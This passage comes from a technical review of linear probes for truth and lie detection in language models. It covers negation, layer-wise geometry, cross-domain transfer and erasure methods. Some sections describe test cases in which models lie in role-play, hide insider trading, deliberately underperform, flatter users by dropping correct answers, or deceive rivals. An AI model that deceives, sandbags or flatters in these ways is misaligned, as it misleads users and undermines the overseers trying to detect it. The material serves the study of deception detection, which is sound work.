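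Adding negated statements to the training data reduces the contribution of t_P. The table gives the gap between true and false statements along t_G + (2*q* − 1)t_P, which is half the mass-mean direction.

| Affirmative share *q* | Gap on affirmative statements | Gap on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.75 | 4.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

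The gap on negated statements is 2(1 − 2.25(2*q* − 1)), which is negative when *q* is above about 0.72. So a data set in which a quarter of the statements are negated still gives a direction that scores false negated statements above true ones. At *q* = 0.5 the t_P term disappears, and the mass-mean direction recovers t_G.

If negation is more common among the false statements than among the true ones, the average difference between affirmative and negated activations doesn't cancel, even when the dataset is balanced overall. The fitted direction then also reflects the presence of "not".

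Whether a direction fitted on affirmative statements reverses on negated ones depends on the lengths of t_G and t_P. If t_P is shorter than t_G and at right angles to it, the gap on negated statements stays positive even at *q* = 1, so the probe still works on them, though less well than on affirmative statements.

### Testing for more than two components

Bürger and colleagues compared topics to look for truth directions besides t_G and t_P. They used six topics, each with an affirmative and a negated version, which gives twelve differences between the mean activations for true and false statements. These differences could point in up to twelve independent directions.

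They centred the activations of each set on its mean, averaged the true and false statements separately, and applied principal component analysis to the averages. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. With affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance and the others far less. With both kinds of statement, the first two components together explained more than 60%. These two components nearly matched the fitted vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.98 to t_G and 0.97 to t_P.

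Adding the German sentences and the sentences with "and" or "or" did not produce a third component of similar size. This is reasonably good evidence that two shared directions dominate, since the added sentences could have spread the variance over many more. The remaining variance, which is more than a third of the total in LLaMA3-8B, could still be relevant to truth. The analysis also covers only variance associated with truth. In the original activations, which vary mostly for other reasons, the same two components explain about 10% of the variance.

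Bürger and colleagues also projected both directions out of the training activations and fitted a new truth direction to what was left. This direction still separated true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth, so they train on equal numbers of statements from each topic.

This failure is partly due to arithmetic. If all six topics contribute equally to the fit, t_G and t_P are averages over the topics, so the parts of the true-false differences that remain after the projection sum to zero across the topics. A direction aligned with the remainder for cities must then point against the remainders for the other topics on average.

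Another result from the same test suggests more shared structure. When Bürger and colleagues added sentences with "and" to the training data, the direction fitted after the projection worked again on "and" and "or" sentences about other topics. They consider this structure minor, because a direction fitted on affirmative and negated statements already works well on such sentences and no third large component appeared. They say the truth subspace has "at least" two dimensions and that other kinds of statement may reveal more.

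### What the second direction might represent

Despite its name, the "polarity-sensitive truth direction" t_P may record whether the two things named in a sentence belong together. In the table of Paris sentences, τ*p* is +1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France and −1 whenever it pairs Paris with Japan, with or without the word "not". On this simpler reading, t_P is not a second representation of truth, and the model computes the effect of "not" separately.

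Marks and Tegmark had made much the same suggestion, that a model might represent both truth and "close association", as between Beijing and China. The two features are positively correlated in affirmative statements about cities and negatively correlated in negated ones. Training a probe on affirmative statements alone therefore doesn't determine which feature it uses, but a probe trained on both kinds of statement can rely only on truth.

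The likelihood of the text is another candidate, since its correlation with truth also changes sign under negation. In Marks and Tegmark's Spanish translations, the correlation is 0.95 for the original statements and −0.89 for the negated ones.

Comparisons between numbers partly test these two readings. A sentence such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" is grammatically affirmative, so the polarity reading predicts that true and false comparisons should differ along both t_P and t_G. Bürger and colleagues found that they differ only along t_G, and suggest that the model doesn't always classify a sentence as affirmative or negated. The association reading fits this result without such an exception, because fifty-one and sixty-seven have no special connection whether the sentence is true or false. Neither reading explains why Marks and Tegmark saw opposite truth directions for "larger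 than" and "smaller than" in LLaMA-2-13B, unless that model represents "smaller" as a kind of negation.

If t_P records association, then truth may need only one direction, and the second appears because association is easily mistaken for truth. Interventions could help decide between the readings. For example, researchers could change activations along t_P alone and check whether the model's judgement of a negated sentence changes. Bürger and colleagues did not intervene on either direction. In the interventions described earlier, Marks and Tegmark moved activations along one fitted direction at a time.

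### TTPD and role-played lies

Bürger and colleagues turned their analysis into a classifier called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It learns t_G from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. It then uses logistic regression to learn a polarity direction, which points from negated to affirmative statements regardless of their truth. TTPD reduces each activation to its projections onto these two directions, and a second logistic regression uses them to predict whether the statement is true.

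The polarity direction detects whether a sentence is negated. This lets the classifier set different thresholds for affirmative and negated sentences, because the best threshold along t_G differs slightly between them. Despite its name, the polarity direction is different from t_P, so TTPD uses only one of the two truth directions. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a non-linear classifier using both might do better, and they expect that adding t_P would greatly improve results in Gemma-7B.

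They compared TTPD with mass-mean probes, logistic regression probes, and contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no truth labels and looks for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely. They trained all four on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. They then ran two tests, one on topics the classifiers had not seen and one on role-played scenarios written by Pacchiardi and colleagues. In one scenario, an estate agent under pressure to sell a house knows that it has termites, and a buyer asks about pests.

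| Method | Accuracy on unseen topics | Accuracy on role-played replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Mass-mean | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

The first three methods score almost the same on unseen topics. TTPD and the mass-mean probe score best on role-play, and their results are close because the mass-mean direction on balanced data is already 2t_G, as derived above. TTPD's remaining advantage therefore comes mostly from its threshold. The comparison supports a general truth direction and the use of balanced training data, but it gives little evidence about whether a second truth direction helps to detect lies.

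Logistic regression did worse mainly because it missed lies. It correctly classified 91% of the clearly truthful replies but only 57% of the clear lies, and its accuracy on lies varied widely with the training sample. Its direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with almost 1 for t_G. TTPD's errors came mostly from a badly placed threshold. It had the same problem on statements about cities, where t_G separated true from false perfectly but TTPD still labelled about 200 false statements as true.

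The role-play test was small. LLaMA3-8B wrote 208 replies to 26 scenarios, each in two versions, one with an incentive to lie and one without. The first author sorted the replies by hand, and the accuracies in the table cover only the 49 unambiguous lies and 55 unambiguous truthful replies. TTPD was right 59% of the time on 18 lies that he judged ambiguous, such as admitting to "a minor issue with termites about a year ago".

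Most lies also came from scenarios with an incentive to lie, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting the incentive. Only six replies were honest despite such an incentive. TTPD classified these correctly 82% of the time on average, and the mass-mean probe classified all of them correctly. These results are encouraging, but six replies are too few to rule out that the classifiers were detecting the incentive.

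### How the two directions change with depth

Bürger and colleagues examined one layer in each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models and concluded that the two-dimensional picture is specific to the chosen layer. Their main example is Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 8, but its AUROC on the negated versions was near 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both kinds of statement well.

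Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of it and t_G about 0.09. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was declining. Poulis and colleagues interpret the two-dimensional subspace as a transitional stage in the model's computation of truth.

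They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity. But a probe that responded only to polarity would give all affirmative statements the same score, so it could not tell true ones from false ones. A probe that tracks τ*p* should have an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, so that result fits the association reading. On that reading, the early layers represent that Paris and France go together, and later layers compute how "not" changes the claim.

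Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. Further on, the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a model might build up more abstract features as it processes a text.

The equation for *a* connects the two observations. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions is

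(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the vectors. This is close to −1 when t_P dominates, 0 when the lengths are equal, and close to 1 when t_G dominates. Those are the three stages that Marks and Tegmark saw. The variance shares stand in for the squared lengths, so the figures from Poulis and colleagues imply a similarity of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. At layer 7, a mass-mean probe would need a training set with less than about 62% affirmative statements to rank negated ones correctly.

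The layer-by-layer results thus support the two-term equation but limit what we can conclude from it about the model as a whole. Both directions explain some variance at layers 7, 12 and 16, but their relative size changes. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in six models, including versions of Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA. But they used the same rule to choose the layer in each model, so they may have examined every model at a similar stage.

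But depth doesn't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from the last nine of their model's 60 layers, where t_G should have been dominant if the pattern from Llama-3.1-8B applied. Their model was older, their statements were less uniform and their detector was non-linear, and any of these differences could explain the failure.

Poulis and colleagues also found that the best layer depends on the task. Simple facts became separable in the early to middle layers, whereas equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" became separable much later. Some tasks produced no strong truth direction at any layer. Probes reached an AUROC of nearly 1 on claims about how many of two named cities are in a given country, but only about 0.75 when the claims listed five cities. AUROC had already dropped with three cities, where the model can no longer judge the claim by checking whether both cities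 match.

The fitted direction also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the direction had low cosine similarity with the one for the bare statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts with this question, but not without it. Transfer improved in a different pattern in the Gemma models. So even a direction that is stable under negation at one layer may change when a question precedes the same statement.

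### More capable models and other logical forms

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that weaker models, not the probes, are responsible for the failure on negation. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The models ranged from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, in base and instruction-tuned versions.

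The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The choice between a simple linear probe and a neural network made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues conclude that capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

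Success here meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar for a claim of consistency. Bao and colleagues also used a single layer in each model, so we can't tell from their comparison whether capability or depth explains the differences between models. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the variance shares of t_G and t_P are about equal. Under the two-term equation, a probe fitted on affirmative statements should then be close to reversing, and small differences between topics should determine whether it does. Success on four topics out of six is consistent with that. A larger model could do better because its t_P is always small, or because the layer chosen comes after the transition.

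Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their main experiments, partly because they expected the affirmative and general directions to converge in capable models. They also found that TTPD's outputs resembled those of the mass-mean probe on a set of yes-or-no questions. The outputs would be similar even in a weak model if the training data were balanced, because the two methods would then use nearly the same direction.

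Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on sentences joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe did better than chance on both kinds of compound sentence, but scores on "or" were clearly lower for statements about animals, elements and Spanish words. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret. Bürger and colleagues had earlier found that adding negated statements to the training data improved performance on compound sentences, and that also adding compound sentences helped little further. Both results suggest that a direction fitted on a balanced set of simple statements captures something more general than their grammar.

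Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes weren't creating the structure they found. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, AUROCs for statements about animals ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. Probes fitted on simple statements also helped somewhat in identifying correct answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55.3% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 64.1% of the answers that a probe classed as true, which made up 80% of the total.

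### Balanced probes on lies told in character

Bürger returned to the problem in September 2026 with a new team, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). They asked three models to answer factual questions as 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it is faithful to the character. By that definition, a truth probe should rank the assistant's answers above the character's.

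Two of the probes they tested were trained on the kind of data that the two-direction account recommends, a balanced mix of affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. Both use logistic regression. One was fitted on bare statements, like the original truth probes, and reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on the role-played answers in Llama-3.3-70B. The other was fitted on the same statements written as replies in a chat and reached 0.90. The format of the training data therefore mattered a good deal, even when the data was balanced.

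von Klinski and colleagues then built tests in which truth conflicts with some other property. In one, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one. The two probes scored 0.98 and 1.00. This is what the algebra leads one to expect. In statements of this kind, likelihood tends to follow τ*p*, so an even mixture of affirmative and negated statements largely removes it from the fitted direction.

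Balancing did not help when telling the truth conflicted with following an instruction. In this test, the model is given a sum and told to answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and a wrong answer is in square brackets. The probes scored 0.07 and 0.11, so they nearly always ranked the wrong answer higher. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that truth and compliance are correlated in the data used to train such probes. That is plausible for the chat version, in which the user asks for a fact and only a true statement fulfils the request, but less so for the probe trained on bare statements, which contain no instruction to follow.

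To fix this, von Klinski and colleagues added another contrast to the training data. They kept the affirmative and negated statements in chat form, added a third topic, and included yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. They labelled the replies by factual correctness, so the true reply to these questions disobeys the instruction. A logistic regression probe trained on this mixture scored 0.98 on the role-played answers, and did equally well when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. It also scored 1.00 on the likelihood and compliance tests, but they had designed the training data to remove those two confounds.

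The improved probe still uses a single direction. In the earlier data, truth was correlated with another property. The new examples helped the probe by breaking that correlation, which is also how negated statements help a mass-mean probe. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that many more such properties remain to be found.

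## The view that many directions coexist, some general and some specific to a domain

A direction that separates true from false affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, and directions also fail when the subject or the task changes. Several studies concluded from such failures that a model has many separate representations of truth. In February 2026, Ying and colleagues proposed a compromise in which some directions work in every domain, some work in only one, and others fall in between. The disagreement is largely about what these failures can prove.

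### Probes that transfer only between similar tasks

The evidence for separate truth directions comes mainly from experiments in which models answer questions in their own words. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten data sets, including trivia, maths problems, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Linear probes then predicted whether each answer was correct.

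The probes worked best at the words that decide whether an answer is right, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe at those words had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the answer.

Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other data sets. To count a reversed direction as a success, they turned a score of 0.3, for example, into 0.7. No pair can score below 0.5 on that measure, and even a useless probe will usually score slightly above it, so it means little that most pairs scored above 0.5.

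A more informative test by Orgad and colleagues compares the probes with a simpler detector, which ignores the activations and uses only the lowest score that the model's output layer gave to any token of the exact answer. Probes trained on one task and tested on another rarely beat this detector, except when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness. But a probe that only matches the simpler detector could still be detecting a general signal of confidence, so the result doesn't rule out a shared direction.

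*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compares the directions of logistic regression probes fitted on seven sets of questions about general knowledge, biology, mathematics and short texts. The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge sets but not between those sets and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the directions for two general-knowledge sets had a similarity above 0.7.

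"Orthogonal" is too strong here. Two random vectors in that model's 3,584-dimensional space usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. The correctness directions of Armstrong and colleagues are closer to orthogonal, with every pair's cosine similarity below 0.16 in three of their five models.

Azizian and colleagues also fitted probes that set most weights to zero, and found that the probes for most pairs of tasks shared fewer than 15% of the coordinates they used. This low overlap is weaker evidence for separate directions than it seems, because when several coordinates carry the same information, such a probe tends to keep one and drop the rest. Two probes can therefore use different coordinates to detect the same information.

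Even a probe trained on six tasks did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that seventh task. Combining the six separate directions did not close the gap, and neither did a non-linear network with 16 specialised parts. When Azizian and colleagues used probes to filter answers on a new task, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter threshold cut the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

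However, a single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. CH-Wang and colleagues had already suggested a possible explanation in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), where probes for detecting made-up content also did not transfer between tasks. They said that each probe might have fitted quirks of its own data set, in which case training on many tasks might reveal a common signal. They added that there might also be no common signal to find.

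### Five types of truth and several types of lie

Ying and colleagues tested these possibilities on a wider range of data. The table shows the seven sets that they built or adapted.

| Data set | True or honest | False or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs. |
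| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Calling a wrong act wrong | Calling a wrong act "not wrong" |
| Sycophantic | The model gives the user's answer, which was also its own. | The model drops its own answer and gives the user's. |
| Expectation-inverted | A false statement, when the prompt asks for dishonesty | A true statement, after the same prompt |

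Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims, about 1,200 of each. It wrote true claims, then made false ones by changing a number, substituting wrong information or inserting "not". The researchers removed unclear claims by hand. The word "not" is probably still more common among the false claims, so a direction fitted on these data could partly detect that word.

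The sycophantic set has tighter controls. The researchers recorded Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's answers to multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, then repeated the questions with a note from a supposed expert, such as a professor of physics, who favoured one of the options. The model changed its answer to match the expert in only 8.5% of cases. Each of these cases is paired with one in which the same expert favours the model's original answer to the same question. The model agrees with the expert in both, so a probe cannot identify the lie by detecting agreement alone.

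Ying and colleagues also used three older tests in which the model writes its own deceptive replies. In one, it trades on inside information and hides that it did so. In another, it deliberately underperforms, and in the third, it plays a character with a reason to lie.

They fitted logistic regression probes to activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples from its own data set. Probes for the five truth types transferred well to each other and to some of the older tests. For example, a probe fitted on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But transferred probes scored only about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

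The choice of layer may have exaggerated this contrast. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the fitting method that gave the best transfer among the five truth types. Another layer might have been better for sycophantic lies.

A single probe trained on all the data sets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe, including on the two kinds of lie that the other probes had failed on. The pattern of transfer was similar in Llama-3.1-8B.

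### What the expectation-inverted set measures

The low score on expectation-inverted lies could come from a probe that detects truth, because that set reverses the labels. Let τ again be the truth value, +1 or −1, and let *c* be +1 when the context calls for true statements and −1 when it calls for false ones. Ying and colleagues count a reply as honest when τ*c* is +1. In their five truth types *c* is always +1, so τ and τ*c* are the same and a probe trained on them could learn either. In the inverted set *c* is −1, so a probe that reads τ would score 0 and one that reads τ*c* would score 1.

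One would expect a score near 0.55 if the fitted direction mixed the two. Conversely, a probe fitted on inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, so it ranked most of the statements in the wrong order.

The probe trained on all the data sets does well on both kinds, so it can't be tracking factual truth. It must use something closer to τ*c*, which is whether a statement fits what the context calls for. Using it to catch false statements would give the wrong ranking whenever a prompt asked for falsehoods. Von Klinski and colleagues labelled replies by factual correctness instead and also found a single direction that worked on their tests. Which "general" direction a joint fit returns therefore depends on the labels.

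*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar problem in versions of Gemma and Qwen that often deceive rivals in a task but must answer allies truthfully. With allies, the true answer is also the prescribed one. A probe fitted only on cases with allies had an AUROC near 0 where the true and prescribed answers differ, while a probe fitted on a mixture of cases scored near 1.

### What a failed transfer can prove

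Armstrong and colleagues argue that if a model used one generic concept of correctness, the directions fitted on different tasks would be strongly aligned. Ying and colleagues reply that a probe fitted on one domain combines general and domain-specific directions, and that the domain-specific part can make the probe fail in other domains even if a general direction exists.

Suppose that activations have three coordinates and that there are two domains, biology and history. The first coordinate is higher by 1 for true statements than for false ones in both domains. The second is higher by 3 for true statements in biology, but in history it varies for reasons unrelated to truth. The third is higher by 3 for true statements in history, but varies for unrelated reasons in biology. Among the true statements in a domain, and likewise among the false ones, a coordinate has a standard deviation of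 0.3 if it is related to truth in that domain and 5 if it is not.

The linear discriminant for biology is (1, 3, 0) and the one for history is (1, 0, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.1. True history statements score 1 higher on average than false ones along the biology direction, but the second coordinate gives the scores a standard deviation of about 15. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.52. But (1, 0, 0) has an AUROC of 0.99 in both domains, and a discriminant fitted on both domains together puts nearly all its weight on the first coordinate.

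Good transfer is equally ambiguous. If the second coordinate were constant in history, the biology direction would score 0.99 there, even though most of its weight is on a coordinate unrelated to truth in history.

The argument corrects an overreach in the earlier papers, but a joint probe that works in every domain doesn't prove that the model has a general truth variable either. Like a steering vector, a probe can combine separate directions. The sum of a biology direction and a history direction could separate true from false in both domains, provided that statements in each domain barely change the activations along the other domain's direction. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a combination, which would explain why it steered the model poorly. Under their definition, a combination still counts as a truth direction because a probe can read truth from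 it.

Testing on new domains can help to tell the two cases apart. A variable that the model uses everywhere should also work in a domain left out of the fit, but there is no reason to expect that of a combination. Azizian and colleagues found that training on six tasks was not enough for a probe to work on the seventh. Ying and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Liu and colleagues (2024), whose probes trained on more than 40 data sets transferred well to new tasks. The joint probe that Ying and colleagues trained themselves scored well, but all the domains it was tested on were part of its training.

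### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

Low cosine similarities between probes are the other main evidence for separate truth directions. Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor measure because it counts every dimension equally. The activations they study have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation lies in no more than a couple of hundred. Two probes can differ in all the other dimensions and still give almost the same scores.

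They therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. For two probe directions *u* and *v*, the weighted version (also called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity) is

*u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* · *v*ᵀΣ*v*)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It is unaffected by any difference between *u* and *v* along dimensions in which those data don't vary. The biology and history example shows how much this matters. The table compares the two directions on history statements.

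| Second coordinate in history | Ordinary cosine | Weighted cosine | AUROC of the biology probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies for unrelated reasons | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The ordinary cosine is the same in both rows, although the probe fails in one and works in the other. In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine between a probe and one trained on the test domain accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of data sets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In the data of Azizian and colleagues, the ordinary cosine accounted for 35% of the loss in performance when a probe moved to another task.

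*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that, in the later layers, the probe fitted on allies and the probe fitted on the mixture had an ordinary cosine of about 0.55, yet ranked answers in opposite orders where truth and the prescribed answer differ. Their scores on those answers must therefore be negatively correlated, despite the positive cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why a probe's AUROC has an almost linear relationship with its weighted cosine with the best probe for the test domain. Let *s* be the difference between the probe's average scores on true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the classes are the same size and the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(*s*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best probe separates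 the classes very well, the weighted cosine is close to *s*/√(4 + *s*²). At *s* = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the weighted cosine is 0.45; at *s* = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both rise quickly at first and then level off as *s* increases, so a plot of one against the other is almost straight.

The relationship held in three models and for unrelated tasks such as sentiment and gender classification, with an R² of at least 0.93. It was weaker for mean-difference directions, which include many honesty directions, with an R² of 0.79. The measure also can't be used to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of lie, because computing it requires labelled examples of that lie, which would be enough to test the probe directly. It is mainly useful for showing that a low ordinary cosine between two truth directions is weak evidence that they represent different things.

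### Removing one direction after another

Each linear fit returns one direction, so to find more, researchers have to remove the first and fit again. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure for this called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of every activation.
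3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, because the data no longer vary along those. One round is rarely enough, since the classifier's direction is usually not the same as the mean difference, and part of the gap between the class means remains for the next classifier to use.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the procedure to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy. The procedure removes only information that linear classifiers can use. Ying and colleagues also looked only for linear structure, and they say that a model may represent truth in non-linear ways as well.

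Stratified iterative nullspace projection removes general directions first and more specific ones later. The first stage trained on all domains together and removed five directions, one after another. The second removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. The last stage ran the procedure on each domain separately.

The first direction from the joint stage classified every domain well, with accuracies from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also worked across domains. Most directions from the last stage were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. The main text lists 14 directions removed before that last stage and the appendix lists 22, so the exact counts deserve little weight. (Whether the number of rounds measures a concept's dimension is a separate problem.)

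The procedure partly guarantees this result, because the directions that remain after it removes whatever the domains share are bound to transfer poorly. The evidence for domain-specific information is that these directions still classify new examples from their own domain, which the procedure did not guarantee. But that information might not be about truth. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the false versions of four of the five truth types, and it may have altered definitions in one recognisable way and stories in another. A direction that detected such a pattern would look like a truth direction specific to one domain.

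### Erasing one type of truth

To look for directions that serve some domains but not others, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). Its goal is to stop every linear classifier from predicting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, making the class means equal is enough, and LEACE does this in three steps:

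1. Rescale the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the part of each activation that lies in the directions correlated with the label.
3. Convert that part back to the original scale and subtract it from the activation.

For two classes, the steps reduce to a short formula. Let δ be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and *w* = Σ⁻¹δ, which points the same way as the linear discriminant. LEACE replaces *h* with

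*h* − [(*w·h* − *w·*μ) / (*w·*δ)] δ

It uses the discriminant to measure how far an activation lies towards one class, then moves the activation back along the mean difference. An ordinary projection uses the same vector for both steps.

Ying and colleagues erased one truth type at a time, trained new probes on the edited activations and tested them on every domain. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other types still worked almost perfectly in their own domains. The theorem makes the fall to chance likely but does not guarantee it. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out, AUROC depends on how a probe ranks examples, and a ranking can still be informative when the means are equal.

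After one domain was erased, a probe trained on one of the remaining domains often still worked on some of the others but failed completely on the rest. Which ones failed depended on both the erased domain and the training domain. Neither a single shared direction nor entirely separate directions would produce this pattern. Erasing a single shared direction should damage all transfers in the same way, and if the directions were entirely separate, erasing one domain would leave transfer between two others unchanged.

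Ying and colleagues estimated how much truth information each possible group of domains shares. They attributed most of it to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than to one shared by all domains or to directions specific to a single domain. The estimate relies on the crude assumption that a probe's AUROC above chance is the sum of contributions from the shared directions. This can hold only over a limited range, because AUROC never exceeds 1. Still, the estimate is consistent with the idea that the probe trained on all domains combines several partly shared directions.

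### Sycophantic lies before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with their chat versions, which have had further training (post-training). They fitted probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base version to 0.62 in the chat version of the 70B Llama model, and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8B model. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.55, because the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main test and were fitted without ethical statements.

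The directions for sycophantic lies and for the other truth types were also less similar in the chat models. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. The comparison can't establish that explanation, because post-training changes many other things. The shift also depends somewhat on the method, since in two pairs of Qwen models it appeared only with the stronger penalty.

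A truth direction fitted on a base model may therefore work less well on the chat version. Even in the base models, an AUROC of 0.74 would be too low for a reliable detector. Ying and colleagues recommend including sycophantic examples in the training data.

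## Whether directions for true statements are directions for honesty

Most of the evidence about the number of truth directions comes from sentences that a model reads, but a lie detector has to work on sentences that the model writes. A truth direction could still be enough for this. If the direction shows whether the model represents a statement as true, then a low score on the model's own reply means the model has asserted something it represents as false, and no separate honesty direction is needed. The general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues passed a small test of this kind on role-played lies. But the argument holds only if the direction still tracks truth when a prompt asks for falsehoods, and if every assertion the model represents as false is a lie.

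Marks and Tegmark did not treat directions for true statements as directions for honesty. They excluded from their study both compliance with requests for wrong answers and deception, including insincere opinions such as "I like that plan".

### When truth, expectation and intent disagree

A true reply is usually also what the user wants and what the model represents as true, and the model usually doesn't intend to mislead. These four replies have different combinations of these properties.

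| Reply | Is it true? | Does it fit what the user asked for or expects? | Does the model represent it as true? | Is it meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to act dishonestly, a model says that Paris is in France. | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A model had correctly answered B, but says A when a mistaken professor prefers A. | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Told to play a flat-earther, a model says that the Earth is flat. | No | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
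| A model that rates a plan badly tells its author "I like that plan." | No fact about the world is at stake | Yes | No | Yes |

Ying and colleagues count the first reply as a lie because it goes against the user's expectation. If lying means asserting something the model represents as false, the reply is honest but disobedient.

The second reply could be flattery or an honest change of mind. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a prompt sometimes changes what a model believes instead of making it lie. A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model that gives it too much weight is mistaken but not dishonest. A model that still represents B as correct is flattering the professor, but may give exactly the same reply.

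Smith and colleagues want detectors for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They contrast this with a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A truth direction might correctly flag the model's answers as false, but it wouldn't show whether the model gave them for a purpose.

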